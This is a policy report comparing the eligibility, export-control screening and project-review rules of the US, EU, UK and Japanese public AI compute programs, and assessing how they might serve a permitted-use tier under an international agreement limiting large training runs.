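# Access and vetting rules of public AI compute programs, and their possible use in an international compute agreement

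## The programs and the idea of a permitted-use tier

Public AI compute programs give researchers, and often small companies, time on large government-funded computers. These computers hold thousands of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips developers use to train and run most AI models, and few universities could afford that many. Applicants describe a project, and those whose projects pass review receive a fixed amount of machine time, often at no charge. Four of the main programs are the US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), the AI Factories of the European Union's EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, the UK's AI Research Resource (AIRR) and Japan's AI Bridging Cloud Infrastructure (ABCI).

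The programs are also relevant to controlling AI by international agreement. If states agreed to limit the largest training runs, they would still want ordinary science to continue, and these four programs already have procedures for deciding who may use large computers and for what. Those procedures were not designed for a treaty, and whether they could serve one depends on exactly what the programs check under their access rules.

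### Four programs

NAIRR matches researchers with computing resources contributed by its partners. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a US federal agency that funds research, launched it as a pilot in January 2024 and leads it with 13 other federal agencies and 28 companies and nonprofits, by NSF's count. The Department of Energy offered time on its Summit supercomputer, Microsoft $20 million in credits for its Azure cloud, and Nvidia $30 million in support, most of it as computing on its own cloud. Voltage Park, a cloud provider, gave NSF one million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. Anthropic made a far smaller contribution, giving ten researchers working on climate change access to its Claude model. A "NAIRR user" may therefore be running jobs on a federal supercomputer, renting servers with donated credits, or just sending queries to a company's model. The supply is also unsteady. In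 September 2025, the cloud offers from Nvidia, Amazon and Google were all on pause, according to Texas Tech University's *Requesting Resources via the NAIRR Pilot* (2025).

The pilot was due to end in January 2026, as Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure* noted, and NSF is now making it permanent. The main step is a five-year, $35 million award to the San Diego Supercomputer Center, which Bruch (2026) announced on 1 September 2026 in *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem*. The center will set up and run a NAIRR Operations Center with the Texas Advanced Computing Center (TACC) in Austin. The Operations Center will build a single national portal, coordinate the public and private suppliers, train and support users, and take over whatever parts of the pilot are worth keeping. None of the listed duties involves buying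 chips, so the computing will still come from partners. The changeover is at an early stage, and NSF's *Super Intelligence* page still listed NAIRR as a pilot after the end of September. Counts of NAIRR's users vary with the date and with what is counted. Bruch gives about 900 research teams and educators, while NSF gives over 800 research projects.

The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking (JU), an EU body founded in 2018 and based in Luxembourg, lets the EU and 38 participating states jointly buy and own supercomputers. According to EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Update*, the EU pays half the purchase cost of the largest machines and about a third for mid-sized ones and upgrades, and it covers similar shares of the running costs. A national computing centre hosts and runs each system. An AI Factory combines one of these systems with data, training and technical staff to help people use it, and gives priority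 to start-ups and other small firms. There are 19 AI Factories, in 16 member states by the European Commission's count. Another 13 "antennas" give researchers and firms elsewhere remote access to a factory's computer. EuroHPC JU gave the same totals for factories and antennas in October 2026.

Many of the factories opened without the main computer they had planned. In January 2026, three of the 19 relied on big systems that EuroHPC had already ordered or built, six were offering access to older machines until their new ones arrived, and ten had only a system in procurement or preparation. The full plan is for 15 new AI supercomputers and one major upgrade (EuroHPC JU, *AI Factories/AI Gigafactories*, 2026). In August 2026, EuroHPC awarded a €387.8 million contract for LUMI-AI in Finland (Helenius, *Bull selected to deliver LUMI-AI supercomputer, powering next-generation AI workloads and beyond*,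 2026). Six countries share the cost with EuroHPC (Stanciuc, *Europe has ordered a €388M AI supercomputer from its own state-owned champion*, 2026). *LUMI AI Factory* (Rißka) gives 2027 as the start date.

The Jülich Supercomputing Centre in Germany operates JUPITER, the flagship already in service. EuroHPC JU's *Our Supercomputers* page lists training language models among JUPITER's intended uses. JUPITER ranked fifth in the November 2026 edition of the TOP500, the twice-yearly ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026). A French machine of the same class, Alice Recoque, should follow in 2027.

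The UK program is smaller, and its second machine changed during 2026. The University of Bristol operates the first, Isambard-AI, which has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, each combining a GPU and an ordinary processor. The UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* calls it the country's most powerful public computing facility. That guidance, last updated in June, still listed the second machine as Dawn, a Cambridge system of 1,024 Intel GPUs. By November the UK government's *AI Research Resource* page listed Zenith instead. Dawn had supported more than 350 projects free of charge, according to Cambridge University Hospitals. In January insideHPC's *UK Invests £36M in AMD-Powered Supercomputer at the Univ. of Cambridge* (2026) described a new Cambridge machine, evidently the one that became Zenith, with AMD's MI355X chips and a sixfold increase in the centre's power. The University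 of Cambridge designed and runs Zenith with money from the science ministry and the national research funder, UKRI, but its account of the launch doesn't give the number of chips.

Isambard-AI and its Cambridge partner serve universities, public-sector researchers and small and medium-sized companies. In the program's first official evaluation, the consultancy London Economics counted 414 projects from 43 universities, according to a summary in Salmon (2026), *The AI Research Resource and the UK’s compute needs*. Capacity met demand during the period studied, but new commitments, above all to start-ups backed by the government's Sovereign AI fund, have begun to strain that capacity. The government has promised to expand the program's capacity twentyfold by 2030.

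Japan's program has the simplest structure of the four. The National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), a public research institute, has run ABCI at its Kashiwa site since August 2018. The third version has been in full operation since January 2025. It has 6,128 Nvidia H200 chips in 766 servers, or "nodes" (Takano, Takizawa and colleagues, *ABCI 3.0*, 2024). The economy ministry, METI, provided an initial ¥36 billion (about $232 million) from an economic security fund (OECD policy entry, *AI Bridging Cloud Infrastructure 3.0 (ABCI 3.0)*, 2026). ABCI has had about 3,000 users from industry, universities and government since 2018. National institutes, universities and start-ups have priority.

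| Program | Who pays | Who operates | Main hardware | Main users | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR (US) | NSF, other agencies, donors of cloud time and software | Many federal, academic and company providers | No machine of its own | Researchers, educators, students | Pilot becoming permanent; Operations Center funded in September |
| AI Factories (EU) | EU and participating states | National computing centres | About 30,000 GPUs across EuroHPC in January, 27,000 more due soon | Start-ups, small firms, researchers | 19 factories, many awaiting their own new system |
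| AIRR (UK) | UK government and UKRI | Universities of Bristol and Cambridge | 5,448 GH200 (Isambard-AI); AMD chips (Zenith) | Universities, public researchers, small and medium-sized firms | Running; Zenith has replaced Dawn |
| ABCI 3.0 (Japan) | METI | AIST | 6,128 H200 | National institutes, universities, start-ups | Running since January 2025 |

Anyone inspecting these programs would care more about the operators listed in the table than about the hardware. All ABCI users submit their work to one scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to nodes, which AIST runs. NAIRR has no single scheduler, because its users are spread across federal centres and company clouds. The Operations Center will coordinate these suppliers but won't own their machines.

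### Hours and operations

Most programs hand out computing in GPU-hours, each equal to one AI chip used for one hour. An allocation, or award, gives a named project a fixed number of GPU-hours to use over a limited period. The UK's Gateway route, for example, offers newcomers up to 10,000 GPU-hours to use within three months. The maximum is enough to run four or five chips continuously for the whole period, or a thousand chips for ten hours.

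A training run is the process in which a computer repeatedly adjusts a model's internal numbers until the model performs well on its training data. People who worry about powerful AI usually measure a run's size in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations it takes, rather than in GPU-hours. Converting GPU-hours to FLOP requires a chip's peak speed and an assumption about how much of that speed training achieves. ABCI's peak speed, in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI training, is 6.22 × 10¹⁸ operations per second over 6,128 chips, or about 10¹⁵ per chip. Over the 3,600 seconds in an hour, each chip can therefore perform at most 3.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Real training never reaches the peak. If it reaches 40 per cent, a reasonable assumption, a GPU-hour yields about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The GH200 chips in Bristol are of the same generation and run at about the same speed, so a full Gateway award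 comes to roughly 1.5 × 10²² FLOP.

Chips differ in capacity, so analysts often convert them into "H100-equivalents", with one Nvidia H100 as the unit. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, estimated the hardware behind the NAIRR pilot at about 29,000 GPUs, 27,500 ordinary processors and six specialised AI systems. Together these had the capacity of only about 5,000 H100s, because much of the equipment was older or built for other work. Programs also report hours in different units. EuroHPC has awarded 145 million node-hours to 2,334 projects since the end of 2021, and a node may hold several GPUs (eight, at ABCI) or none. CSET's total for NAIRR awards, 3.3 million hours or about 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, mixes GPU-hours with node-hours.

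Loose accounting of this kind also produces strange official figures. Salmon reports an estimate by the consultancy Technopolis that UK demand for AI computing already runs at 33 to 40 billion H100-hours a year, with national programs meeting around 15 per cent of advanced demand. But supplying 33 billion hours would take nearly four million H100s running all year without a break, and 15 per cent of that is about a hundred times the most that Isambard-AI could supply. Either the total is far too high or the 15 per cent is not a share of hours. An error of that size would at worst embarrass a research ministry planning its next purchase, but it would be too large for an agreement that set limits in FLOP.

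### What an agreement would restrict, and what it would have to allow

An international compute agreement would be a treaty or looser arrangement in which states promise to stop or limit the largest AI training runs on their territory. No such agreement is in force. Proposals for one would regulate computing power because it is the input to advanced AI that is easiest to count. A very large run needs thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, often for months, whereas one person can remember a better algorithm and take it elsewhere. The central rule would be a compute threshold, the amount of training FLOP above which a run is banned or needs a licence. States might also have to declare their large collections of chips and open them to inspection in some form.

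The chips are general-purpose. Researchers on Zenith are retraining IceNet, a system that forecasts Arctic sea ice, and the same chips could train a chatbot. An agreement that closed large facilities would also end the sea-ice work, and few governments would sign it. An agreement would therefore need a permitted-use tier, a class of computing that it allows, freely or under conditions, while it restricts larger or riskier training. Most science would belong in this tier, along with small models. The tier would also help inspectors, who would not need to investigate computing with an accepted purpose. But it would be the natural place to cheat, because a company or state could split a forbidden run into pieces that each look permitted, or describe it as climate research.

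Public compute programs already resemble this tier. They tie machine time to a named project, cap the amount and set an end date, which is more than most private data centres do for their own staff. That makes them a useful starting point, but they have two weaknesses. First, they developed to ration a subsidy, so their reviewers ask whether a project deserves its hours and have little reason to suspect that the applicant means to run something else. Second, their operators would have to police large-model development, which the governments funding them want more of. Takano and colleagues write that ABCI should now concentrate on national priorities such as "sovereign AI", meaning AI that a country can build without depending on foreign suppliers, and that AIST is relaxing its limits on the size and length of jobs to that end. EuroHPC's stated purpose for the AI Factories includes the development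 of large AI models.

How useful the access rules would be to an agreement therefore depends on how well they can be used to answer five questions about any machine in the tier.

1. Who is using the machine? A name on an application is a start, but the person who logs in, the employer and the eventual owner of the results may all differ.
2. For what purpose? The answer has to be specific enough to separate a permitted project from a restricted one that uses the same chips and much of the same software.
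3. How much computing does the project use? The figure has to be in FLOP, or convertible to it, and has to cover everything the same group receives from other awards and other machines.
4. Is the declared work the work that ran? An approved proposal is evidence of what somebody intended before the project began.
5. Can another state confirm it? An operator may have good answers to everything above and share them with its own government, and a foreign government would still be taking both at their word.

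## Who is allowed in: location, employer and nationality checks

All four programs admit researchers as members of a university, agency or company, and the basic condition is that this organisation is in an eligible country. In most cases, a foreign national with a local job can use the same machine as their colleagues. Japan checks individuals much more closely, but even there residence and foreign ties matter more than nationality.

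### The organisation and its address

NAIRR requires the project lead and all other users to work through an eligible organisation physically based in the US (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026, *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources*). Under this wording, a French postdoc employed by a university in Ohio qualifies, but US citizenship doesn't qualify someone on the staff of a French university. Only a few resources, including some federal facilities with restricted access, require US citizenship.

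NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions* page lists as eligible universities, non-profits, federal agencies and research centres, state, local and tribal agencies, and "startups and small businesses with federal grants". Dahan and colleagues say only that companies "may be eligible". In the summer of 2026, the grants database Granted AI still listed federal funding as the condition for small firms. Individual providers can add their own rules, so admission to NAIRR doesn't guarantee access to every machine in it.

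EuroHPC requires applicants to be established or located in an eligible country, and which countries are eligible depends on when the machine was acquired. For computers acquired before 2020, EuroHPC JU's *FAQs* on the AI Factories list 44 countries and territories, including Israel, Tunisia, Türkiye and the UK. For later machines, according to EuroHPC JU's *Access to EuroHPC Systems*, the applicant must be in an EU member state or a country associated with the Digital Europe or Horizon Europe funding program. The rule for later machines applies to the AI Factories' new supercomputers. Companies can apply to an industrial call reserved for them, and can also join academics and public authorities in a separate call for science and collaborative EU projects.

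The UK's largest open call of 2026, which offered up to 1.4 million GPU-hours per project on Isambard-AI, was open to UK-based applicants from universities, industry and the public sector. The government's guidance, *AI open access call* (2026), required project leads to have a contract that would outlast the project or some other "substantial relationship" with the organisation, and academic leads had to be lecturers or above. The requirement for a lasting relationship would also help an inspector under an international compute agreement, since someone with a continuing job is easier to find and penalise than a short-term visitor. Small companies can use a quicker route called Rapid Access, which offers 20,000 GPU-hours. UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers* page limits Rapid Access to UK-registered businesses with a number from Companies House, the national company register.

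In Japan, the user's organisation signs a contract to use ABCI, which AIST owns. Since April 2024 the contract has been with a company called AIST Solutions, according to AIST's *Agreement of Use for the Shared High-Performance Computer, ABCI* (2024). Under AIST Solutions' terms of use, *共用高性能計算機ABCI利用約款* (2024), eligible organisations are companies registered in Japan; universities, public bodies and non-profits located there; and other approved bodies with their main office in the country. Each organisation appoints a "responsible user" from its own staff, who must supervise the rest of the group. Accounts must be tied to an email address from the user's employer or institution. AIST Solutions revised the terms again in March 2026, and its later notices still refer to the checks on individuals described below.

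### Foreign-owned companies

A foreign company can meet a location rule by registering a local subsidiary. The parent may then direct the subsidiary's work or take the results back to its own country, so an agreement would have to include ownership checks.

Neither of EuroHPC's two published accounts of eligibility sets a condition on ownership. A firm established in Finland with a Chinese or American parent would pass the general test, although each call sets its own detailed conditions, which could be stricter. The UK's Rapid Access route requires a registered business of the right size and has no stated rule about who owns it. Companies House usually has a record of who controls a company, so UKRI could check this in minutes if it had such a rule. In Japan, AIST's *Explanatory Material for Export Control Form 8* (2022) states that foreign-affiliated corporations in Japan do not count as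 foreign organisations.

NAIRR has no general ownership rule either, but its condition about federal grants has a similar effect. The main federal grants for small technology firms come from the Small Business Innovation Research program, which requires a firm to be more than 50 per cent US-owned, according to Granted AI. A foreign-owned start-up with another federal grant could still qualify for NAIRR, but most foreign-owned start-ups probably have no federal grant.

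### Deemed exports

ABCI's checks on individuals come from export-control law, which restricts the transfer of sensitive goods and technology, including designs, software and know-how, to other countries. An engineer in Tokyo can explain a process to a foreign visitor, who can then take that knowledge home. The law therefore treats the explanation itself as an export, known as a "deemed export", even though it took place inside the country.

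The law then has to define who counts as foreign. American rules on deemed exports define this by citizenship and permanent residence. Japan's Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act originally used residence alone. Under ABCI's terms, a foreign national counts as a resident if they work at an office in Japan or have been in the country for six months. A Japanese citizen who moves abroad for two years or more becomes a non-resident.

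Residence alone left an obvious gap, because a foreign government could simply pay somebody who already lived in Japan. In May 2022 Japan extended the controls to residents under strong foreign influence, as ABCI's *“Deemed Export” Control* page explains. The official term for them is people in "specific categories". AIST's *Export Control Form 8* defines three situations that put a resident in this group:

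- They have a contract with a foreign company, organisation or government, and must follow its instructions or owe it a duty of care.
- They receive money or other benefits from a foreign government worth about a quarter of their annual income or more.
- They act in Japan on a foreign government's instructions or requests.

According to AIST's explanatory material, a scholarship that a foreign government pays directly to a student counts, for example, but money it pays to the student's university does not. A seat on the board of a foreign organisation also counts.

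Since fiscal year 2023, every ABCI user has had to declare through the user portal whether any of this applies to them. Anyone who answers yes goes through the same screening as a non-resident. Non-residents, and residents who also hold a position abroad, complete a checklist, which ABCI (2023) publishes in Japanese and English. They give their country of origin, the country they will log in from and all their employers. They also state whether any organisation that employs or pays them is in a country on either of two lists in Japan's export regulations, has military ties, or appears on the economy ministry's list of organisations suspected of involvement with weapons of mass destruction. They must promise not to use ABCI for military purposes. If the screening finds a transfer that needs a licence, AIST must get permission from the economy minister.

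Some of the checklist concerns the research itself. For example, applicants must disclose any work on nuclear fusion, because Japan's ministry associates it with weapons development. But the UK's open call named fusion energy as one of its priority subjects. An agreement with a common list of suspicious topics would first have to resolve such disagreements.

A bigger difficulty is that export law controls technology, whereas a compute agreement would control computing. A user who brings their own code to ABCI might do a very large training run without receiving any controlled technology, while another might need a licence to receive controlled software but never run a job. The screening provides useful information about who people work for, but passing it is little evidence of how much computing they can safely have.

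ABCI is fairly lenient by Japanese standards. AIST Solutions considers non-residents and people in the specific categories case by case, though not all year round. When ABCI reopened for the new fiscal year on 30 April 2026, ABCI (2026) announced that existing groups could add new users, but not non-residents or people in the specific categories "for the time being". Applications for both opened again on 30 June. The University of Tokyo is stricter. Its Information Technology Center (2025) lets the Japanese arms of foreign firms apply for company projects, but every participant must be a resident outside the specific categories, even those who don't use the computer. Its Institute for Solid State Physics, or ISSP (2023), excludes non-residents and people in the categories as a general rule, with exceptions for some university staff and students.

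### Research security in the UK

The UK has its own export-control laws, but AIRR's guidance covers foreign ties mainly through UKRI's due-diligence expectations, called "trusted research and innovation". Under these, a project should know who its partners are, in Britain and abroad, and consider what they might do with the work. Applicants to the 2026 open call answered questions about this in the same document as their scientific case, but the expert assessors did not score those answers.

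One official from a joint team of UKRI and the ministry responsible for science reviews each Rapid Access application. The official considers whether anyone has raised concerns about the project's compliance information, whether the project is in scope, and whether it would benefit from the machine. UKRI aims to give successful applicants access within two weeks of applying. Neither route's guidance lists the countries or relationships that would lead to a refusal, so much depends on the official's judgement. This flexibility probably suits a research funder, but it would make the decisions hard for a foreign government to predict or audit.

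### Who does the checking

| Program and check | Who performs it | Evidence | Declared or verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR: work through a US organisation | The program on application; each provider at sign-up | List of all team members with titles and affiliations | Mostly declared |
| NAIRR: citizenship, for a few resources | The facility concerned | Citizenship given in the application | Declared at first; proof depends on the facility |
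| EuroHPC: place of establishment | EuroHPC JU | Online application form | Declared, but easy to confirm |
| AIRR: UK organisation | UKRI | Application form; company number on Rapid Access | Public register confirms companies |
| AIRR: research security | UKRI and the ministry | Applicant's written answers | Declared, then a matter of judgement |
| ABCI: residence | Responsible user, then AIST Solutions | User details and checklist | Declared; operator can demand more |
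| ABCI: specific categories | Each user, then AIST Solutions | Declaration in the user portal | Declared; a yes leads to screening |

Officials can easily confirm that a university or company exists, but private facts about a user are harder to check. AIST Solutions can't see a user's foreign bank account, and a researcher who secretly takes instructions from a foreign government has every reason to tick "no" on the declaration. The declaration may still deter some people, and it makes a lie easier to punish if it is discovered later, but it can't be the main way of catching someone sent to deceive the program.

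AIST Solutions has more power to follow up than the other programs describe in their guidance. It can question the responsible user, request documents and consult outsiders. It can also overrule an applicant's answer, for instance by treating a foreign student as a non-resident because the student is likely to go home for the summer. If it finds that a user doesn't qualify, it can cancel the group's access and publish the fact.

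### When the team changes

A check at the start of a project goes out of date when somebody new joins. ABCI's terms deal with this most fully. The responsible user must track each user's employer and eligibility and report changes promptly. A group that adds its first non-resident must file a new checklist, and AIST Solutions repeats its export-control review every fiscal year, even for groups that are only renewing. Between reviews, ABCI relies on the responsible user to notice changes such as a colleague accepting a part-time post in another country.

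In February 2026, ABCI (2026) warned groups to appoint at least one more administrator before the annual renewal. A whole group might be unable to resume work if the responsible user, who had submitted its application, retired or went overseas.

The application guidance for the other programs focuses on who is on the team at the start. NAIRR applicants list all team members, including students, and UK applicants list everyone who will use the machine. EuroHPC JU asks for a report when an allocation ends, but its general eligibility guidance has no procedure for personnel changes during the allocation. Anyone who joins one of these projects later would still need an account, so the operator that opens the account is the most likely to notice the change. On NAIRR, that operator could be a federal laboratory, a university or a cloud company, each with a different sign-up process.

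### One group in four countries

Suppose a university chemist wants to train a model that predicts the properties of new materials. Her group includes a visiting researcher who arrived three months ago and still holds a post at a university in a country under export restrictions. She is also working with a start-up that is registered locally but wholly owned by a foreign company.

In the US, the visitor would probably get access, because being physically in the country and working through an American university is enough under NAIRR's general rule. If the chemist asked for a facility that requires citizenship, she'd have to choose another or leave the visitor off the account. Her university would also remain responsible for any export-controlled code, which NAIRR applicants are supposed to flag. The start-up probably wouldn't get access, because it would need a federal grant and its foreign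 parent rules out the most likely one. Its engineers couldn't log in as members of the chemist's team, because every user has to work through an eligible organisation.

Japan would come close to reversing that result. The start-up is a Japanese company for ABCI's purposes, and its staff don't fall into a specific category just because a foreign parent owns their employer, though a founder who also sat on the parent's board would. The visitor's foreign post is enough to require the non-resident checklist, whatever their nationality. The visitor would also have to disclose that their home university is in a listed country, and AIST Solutions could delay or refuse the account. In May 2026 the chemist couldn't have added the visitor to an existing group.

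EuroHPC's general conditions would admit everyone in this example. The university and the start-up are both established in an eligible country, and the conditions include no check on the visitor's nationality or the start-up's ownership. The chemist could apply through the science call with the company as her partner, or the company could apply on its own for industrial access.

The UK result is the hardest to predict. If the chemist is a lecturer with a long enough contract, she could lead the project and name the visitor as a team member. The start-up could apply for Rapid Access with its Companies House number. Both applications would depend on the research-security answers. One official might regard a visitor from a restricted country as ordinary academic exchange, while another might see grounds for concern, particularly with a foreign-owned company also involved.

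The same people doing the same chemistry would get four different answers. If a treaty only required each party to admit "eligible researchers" under its existing rules, the word "eligible" would mean almost nothing.

### How well the programs know their users

The first of the five questions is who is using the machine, and the programs establish names and employers reasonably well. An inspector with access to their files could find out which organisation is behind most projects and who leads them. ABCI's files would also show any foreign ties that each user had disclosed. The inspector would learn much less about who owns the companies, and for NAIRR would have to collect the account records from many providers. None of the application checks can establish that the account holder is the one using the account, although ABCI's terms forbid password sharing.

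Foreign inspectors may never see these files. AIST promises to use the declarations it collects only for export control and related administration. It can share them with the economy ministry and with collaborating partners who manage the technology, but its list of permitted purposes doesn't include showing them to another government. UKRI similarly shares applicants' details with its own ministry to assess applications. An agreement would need either new legal permission for disclosure or a way to confirm users' eligibility without handing over their personal data.

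The exclusions are as much a political problem as a technical one. China also has deemed-export rules, which METI's *Priorities Based on the 2026 Report on Compliance by Major Trading Partners* (2026) lists among the measures added by the country's Export Control Law of 2020. Rival states are therefore likely to treat each other's researchers as a risk. That need not prevent an agreement in which every country keeps a permitted-use tier for its own scientists, since no country would depend on access to a rival's computers. But it would be a serious obstacle to a shared facility, or to any bargain in which some states gave up large training runs in return for research time on other states' computers.

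The same rules would hinder inspections. An official sent by a foreign government to examine ABCI would be a non-resident acting on that government's instructions, which is the kind of person the export checks are meant to stop. If the inspection involved controlled software or technical details of the system, Japan might need to license it as an export. The parties would have to add an exemption for inspectors to their export laws before anyone could verify who was using the machines.

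## How projects are reviewed and access is graded by size

Once a program has confirmed that applicants are eligible, it decides whether to give their project machine time, and how much. Small requests usually need only a short form and a technical check, while larger ones go to expert reviewers, who judge whether the work is worthwhile and whether the team can carry it out. None of the published criteria cover how capable the finished model would be, and the closest any come to covering danger is a general ethics question on two UK routes.

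Most programs offer several routes, each with its own size limit, review and duration. EuroHPC calls them access modes and the UK calls them access routes.

### EuroHPC's modes for companies

A start-up that has never used a supercomputer would normally begin with Playground access, which provides 5,000 GPU-hours for use within three months. The company sends a brief application explaining how its project fits the call. Staff then check that the company is eligible and that the work can run on the chosen machine. This takes at most two working days, according to EuroHPC JU's *Playground Access to AI factories* (2025). Staff handle applications in order of arrival and don't compare them with one another.

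Fast Lane is for companies with some experience of large computers. In *Fast Lane Access to AI factories*, EuroHPC JU limits awards to 50,000 GPU-hours over three months and promises approval within four working days. In *Access to the EuroHPC JU Supercomputers*, IT4Innovations, the Czech national supercomputing centre, gives 10,000 GPU-hours as the minimum and lists technical feasibility as the only test for both Fast Lane and Playground. A company can therefore get ten times the Playground award without anybody assessing the merit of its project.

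According to EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Calls*, merit review begins with Large Scale access, which is for projects that need more than 50,000 GPU-hours over at most a year. Applications have two cut-off dates a month. After a technical check, a panel called the AI Factories Industrial Innovation Group assesses the project's innovation and impact. Successful applicants get access within ten working days of the cut-off.

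The most that a Large Scale project can receive depends on the machine. In late 2025 IT4Innovations put the overall maximum at 2.4 million GPU-hours. The 2026 call text, reproduced in Granted's *EuroHPC JU Large Scale Access to AI Factories for Industrial AI Innovation*, allows up to 4,644,864 on MareNostrum 5 in Barcelona and lists 12 months, the longest duration on offer, as the time needed to use them. At the monthly limit of 339,000, using them all would take nearly 14 months, so a 12-month project could use only about 4.1 million. When Granted copied the text, EuroHPC had closed MareNostrum 5 and the GPU section of Finland's LUMI to new projects because of high demand.

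Some companies skip this review. All three modes are free for small and medium-sized AI companies, while others can pay for commercial access, according to LUMI's *EuroHPC JU access calls for AI Factories*. Under EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Policy* (2025), winners of certain awards from the EIC Accelerator, an EU program that funds start-ups, get priority and need no further evaluation. The judges of those awards presumably assessed the company and its technology, and may never have seen a plan for a training run.

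### Slower review for scientists

Academics and public bodies apply through the separate science call, which companies can join only as part of an EU-funded research project. Awards range from 20,000 to 90,000 node-hours. Each GPU node on MareNostrum 5 or Italy's Leonardo has four GPUs, so the largest award equals 360,000 GPU-hours. The call grants access for six months, although EuroHPC JU (2026) stated 12 months in a June presentation.

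Under EuroHPC JU's *Call for Proposals for AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects* (2025), technical reviewers and scientific peers assess every proposal for excellence, for innovation and impact, and for quality of implementation. The call had six cut-off dates in 2026, with access due within a month of each. Proposals that pass receive time in order of arrival, so a weaker proposal can receive time ahead of a stronger one that arrived later. In the previous version of the call (EuroHPC JU, 2024), reviewers scored each criterion from 0 to 5, and a proposal needed at least 3 on each and 10 overall to pass. EuroHPC JU's 2025 access policy lets EU-funded research projects skip this evaluation as well.

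EuroHPC also has older modes for conventional scientific computing. Its Benchmark and Development modes offer small amounts of computing time for testing and writing code, and require only a technical check. Regular and Extreme Scale access involve full scientific review, and applicants wait up to four months after the deadline for Regular access and up to six for Extreme Scale, according to IT4Innovations' *How to access European supercomputers in 2026*.

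These waits don't rise with the size of the request as consistently as the three industrial modes suggest. Regular access starts at 20,000 node-hours, or 80,000 GPU-hours on a machine with four GPUs per node. A start-up could request fifty times as much through Large Scale access and get an answer in two weeks. The four-month scientific review for Regular access isn't necessarily better at finding dangerous projects, but the difference shows that EuroHPC sets the depth of review partly by who is applying. The largest allocation on offer in 2026 was outside the graded modes, in a competition for AI developers whose winner would get up to 2.5 per cent of EuroHPC's total computing capacity for a year (EuroHPC JU, 2026).

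### The UK's routes

A member of the joint team from UKRI and the science ministry gives each application for the UK's Gateway awards of 10,000 GPU-hours a light review. The reviewer uses three criteria, which UKRI updated in February 2026. The project must be in scope and make some new use of AI, its outputs should benefit the applicants and others, and it should support government priorities. Gateway reviewers don't score the applicants' experience, their estimate of the computing they need, or ethics.

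The priorities include defence, one of the eight sectors in the government's industrial strategy. States would have to settle their differences on defence, as on fusion, because ABCI's export checks require a promise of no military use.

The Innovator route, the tier above Gateway and Rapid Access, offered 50,000 to 150,000 GPU-hours over six months and closed in January 2026. The *AI open access call* took over its subject area in the summer and raised the limit to 1.4 million GPU-hours per project. The call had a total of 8 million GPU-hours, enough for five projects of the maximum size or 160 of the minimum.

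Businesses on these routes also have to pay for part of the project. Under the open call, for instance, machine time can make up at most 45 per cent of a small company's eligible costs for developing a product, and the company has to fund the rest itself. The rule exists to comply with subsidy law, but it also makes a sham project more expensive and leaves accounts that an inspector could examine.

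UKRI expected applicants to the Innovator route to have already used a Gateway or Rapid Access award. If they hadn't, it treated the first month as a trial and held back the full award until they had shown that their work was feasible and could run at a larger scale. UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Dawn AIRR supercomputers* cites the use of at least 10,000 GPU-hours as an example of such proof. Under the open call's guidance, reviewers score the team's previous use of GPUs, and there is no trial month.

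Releasing an award in stages would be very useful to an international agreement, because the operator could stop a project before most of the computing has happened. UKRI's test would need to change, though, because a team secretly training a forbidden model could easily use 10,000 GPU-hours in a month.

### Applicants who review one another

In early November 2025, UKRI planned to have two outside experts review each Innovator application. By December it had switched to distributed peer review, in which applicants assess other applications to the same call. It used the method again for the open call. With distributed peer review, UKRI doesn't have to recruit reviewers or convene a panel.

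Each applicant reviews up to five proposals in three to four weeks, and gives each one to five stars and at least 250 words of comments. Anyone who misses the deadline automatically loses their own application. Reviewers can't use generative AI to prepare their reviews, because the proposals are confidential. The main rules are in *Distributed peer review applicant and reviewer guidance*, which the UK government updated in June 2026.

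Applicants who review each other's proposals might mark down their rivals. To prevent this, UKRI divides applicants into pools, each with its own budget of GPU-hours. Reviewers only see proposals from a different pool, so marking down a good one frees hours for another project in that pool, not for their own. Under UKRI's *AIRR access* (2025), two applicants from the same institution never review each other's work, which makes it harder to trade favours. UKRI can also reject the application of anyone who repeatedly gives low scores without good reasons.

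Reviewers place each proposal in one of three tiers. UKRI funds the top tier first, choosing partly by lottery if there aren't enough compute hours for every project in it. Any remaining hours go to the middle tier, again partly by lottery, until the budget runs out. Proposals in the bottom tier get nothing. Gateway uses the same tiers but gives priority to new users in the top one. A lottery is a reasonable way to share a scarce subsidy among projects of similar quality, because reviewers often can't tell which of two good proposals is better.

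This review process would be a poor way to judge how dangerous a project is. The reviewers are experts in their own fields who want machine time for themselves, and their instructions don't include checking for misuse. They also give a single star rating for the whole proposal. Three stars, defined as "good", means that an application meets most of the criteria, so a proposal with a weak answer on ethics could still earn three stars and then win hours in the draw.

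### NAIRR and the three-page proposal

NAIRR has a quick route for beginners called the start-up request (the name doesn't refer to start-up companies). Applicants fill in an online form, can attach a one-page description, and hear back within two weeks. They get a capped amount of time on a single resource for up to three months, mainly to test their code and measure how much computing the full project will need.

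A full research project requires a proposal of no more than three pages and can run for a year. At least two reviewers assess it, with more for large or complex requests. Dahan and colleagues list six criteria:

- fit with NAIRR's focus areas
- readiness and the prospect of progress soon
- feasibility of the technical approach
- need for NAIRR's resources
- the team's knowledge and experience
- the estimate of resources required, with its justification

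Dahan and colleagues give no upper limit for research requests. After the review, a committee that includes the providers matches successful projects to machines or cloud services and may change the amount. According to NAIRR Pilot, proposals that arrive by the 15th of a month typically get a decision by the end of the next month. Granted's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* described the same monthly cycle after the September 2026 announcement of the Operations Center.

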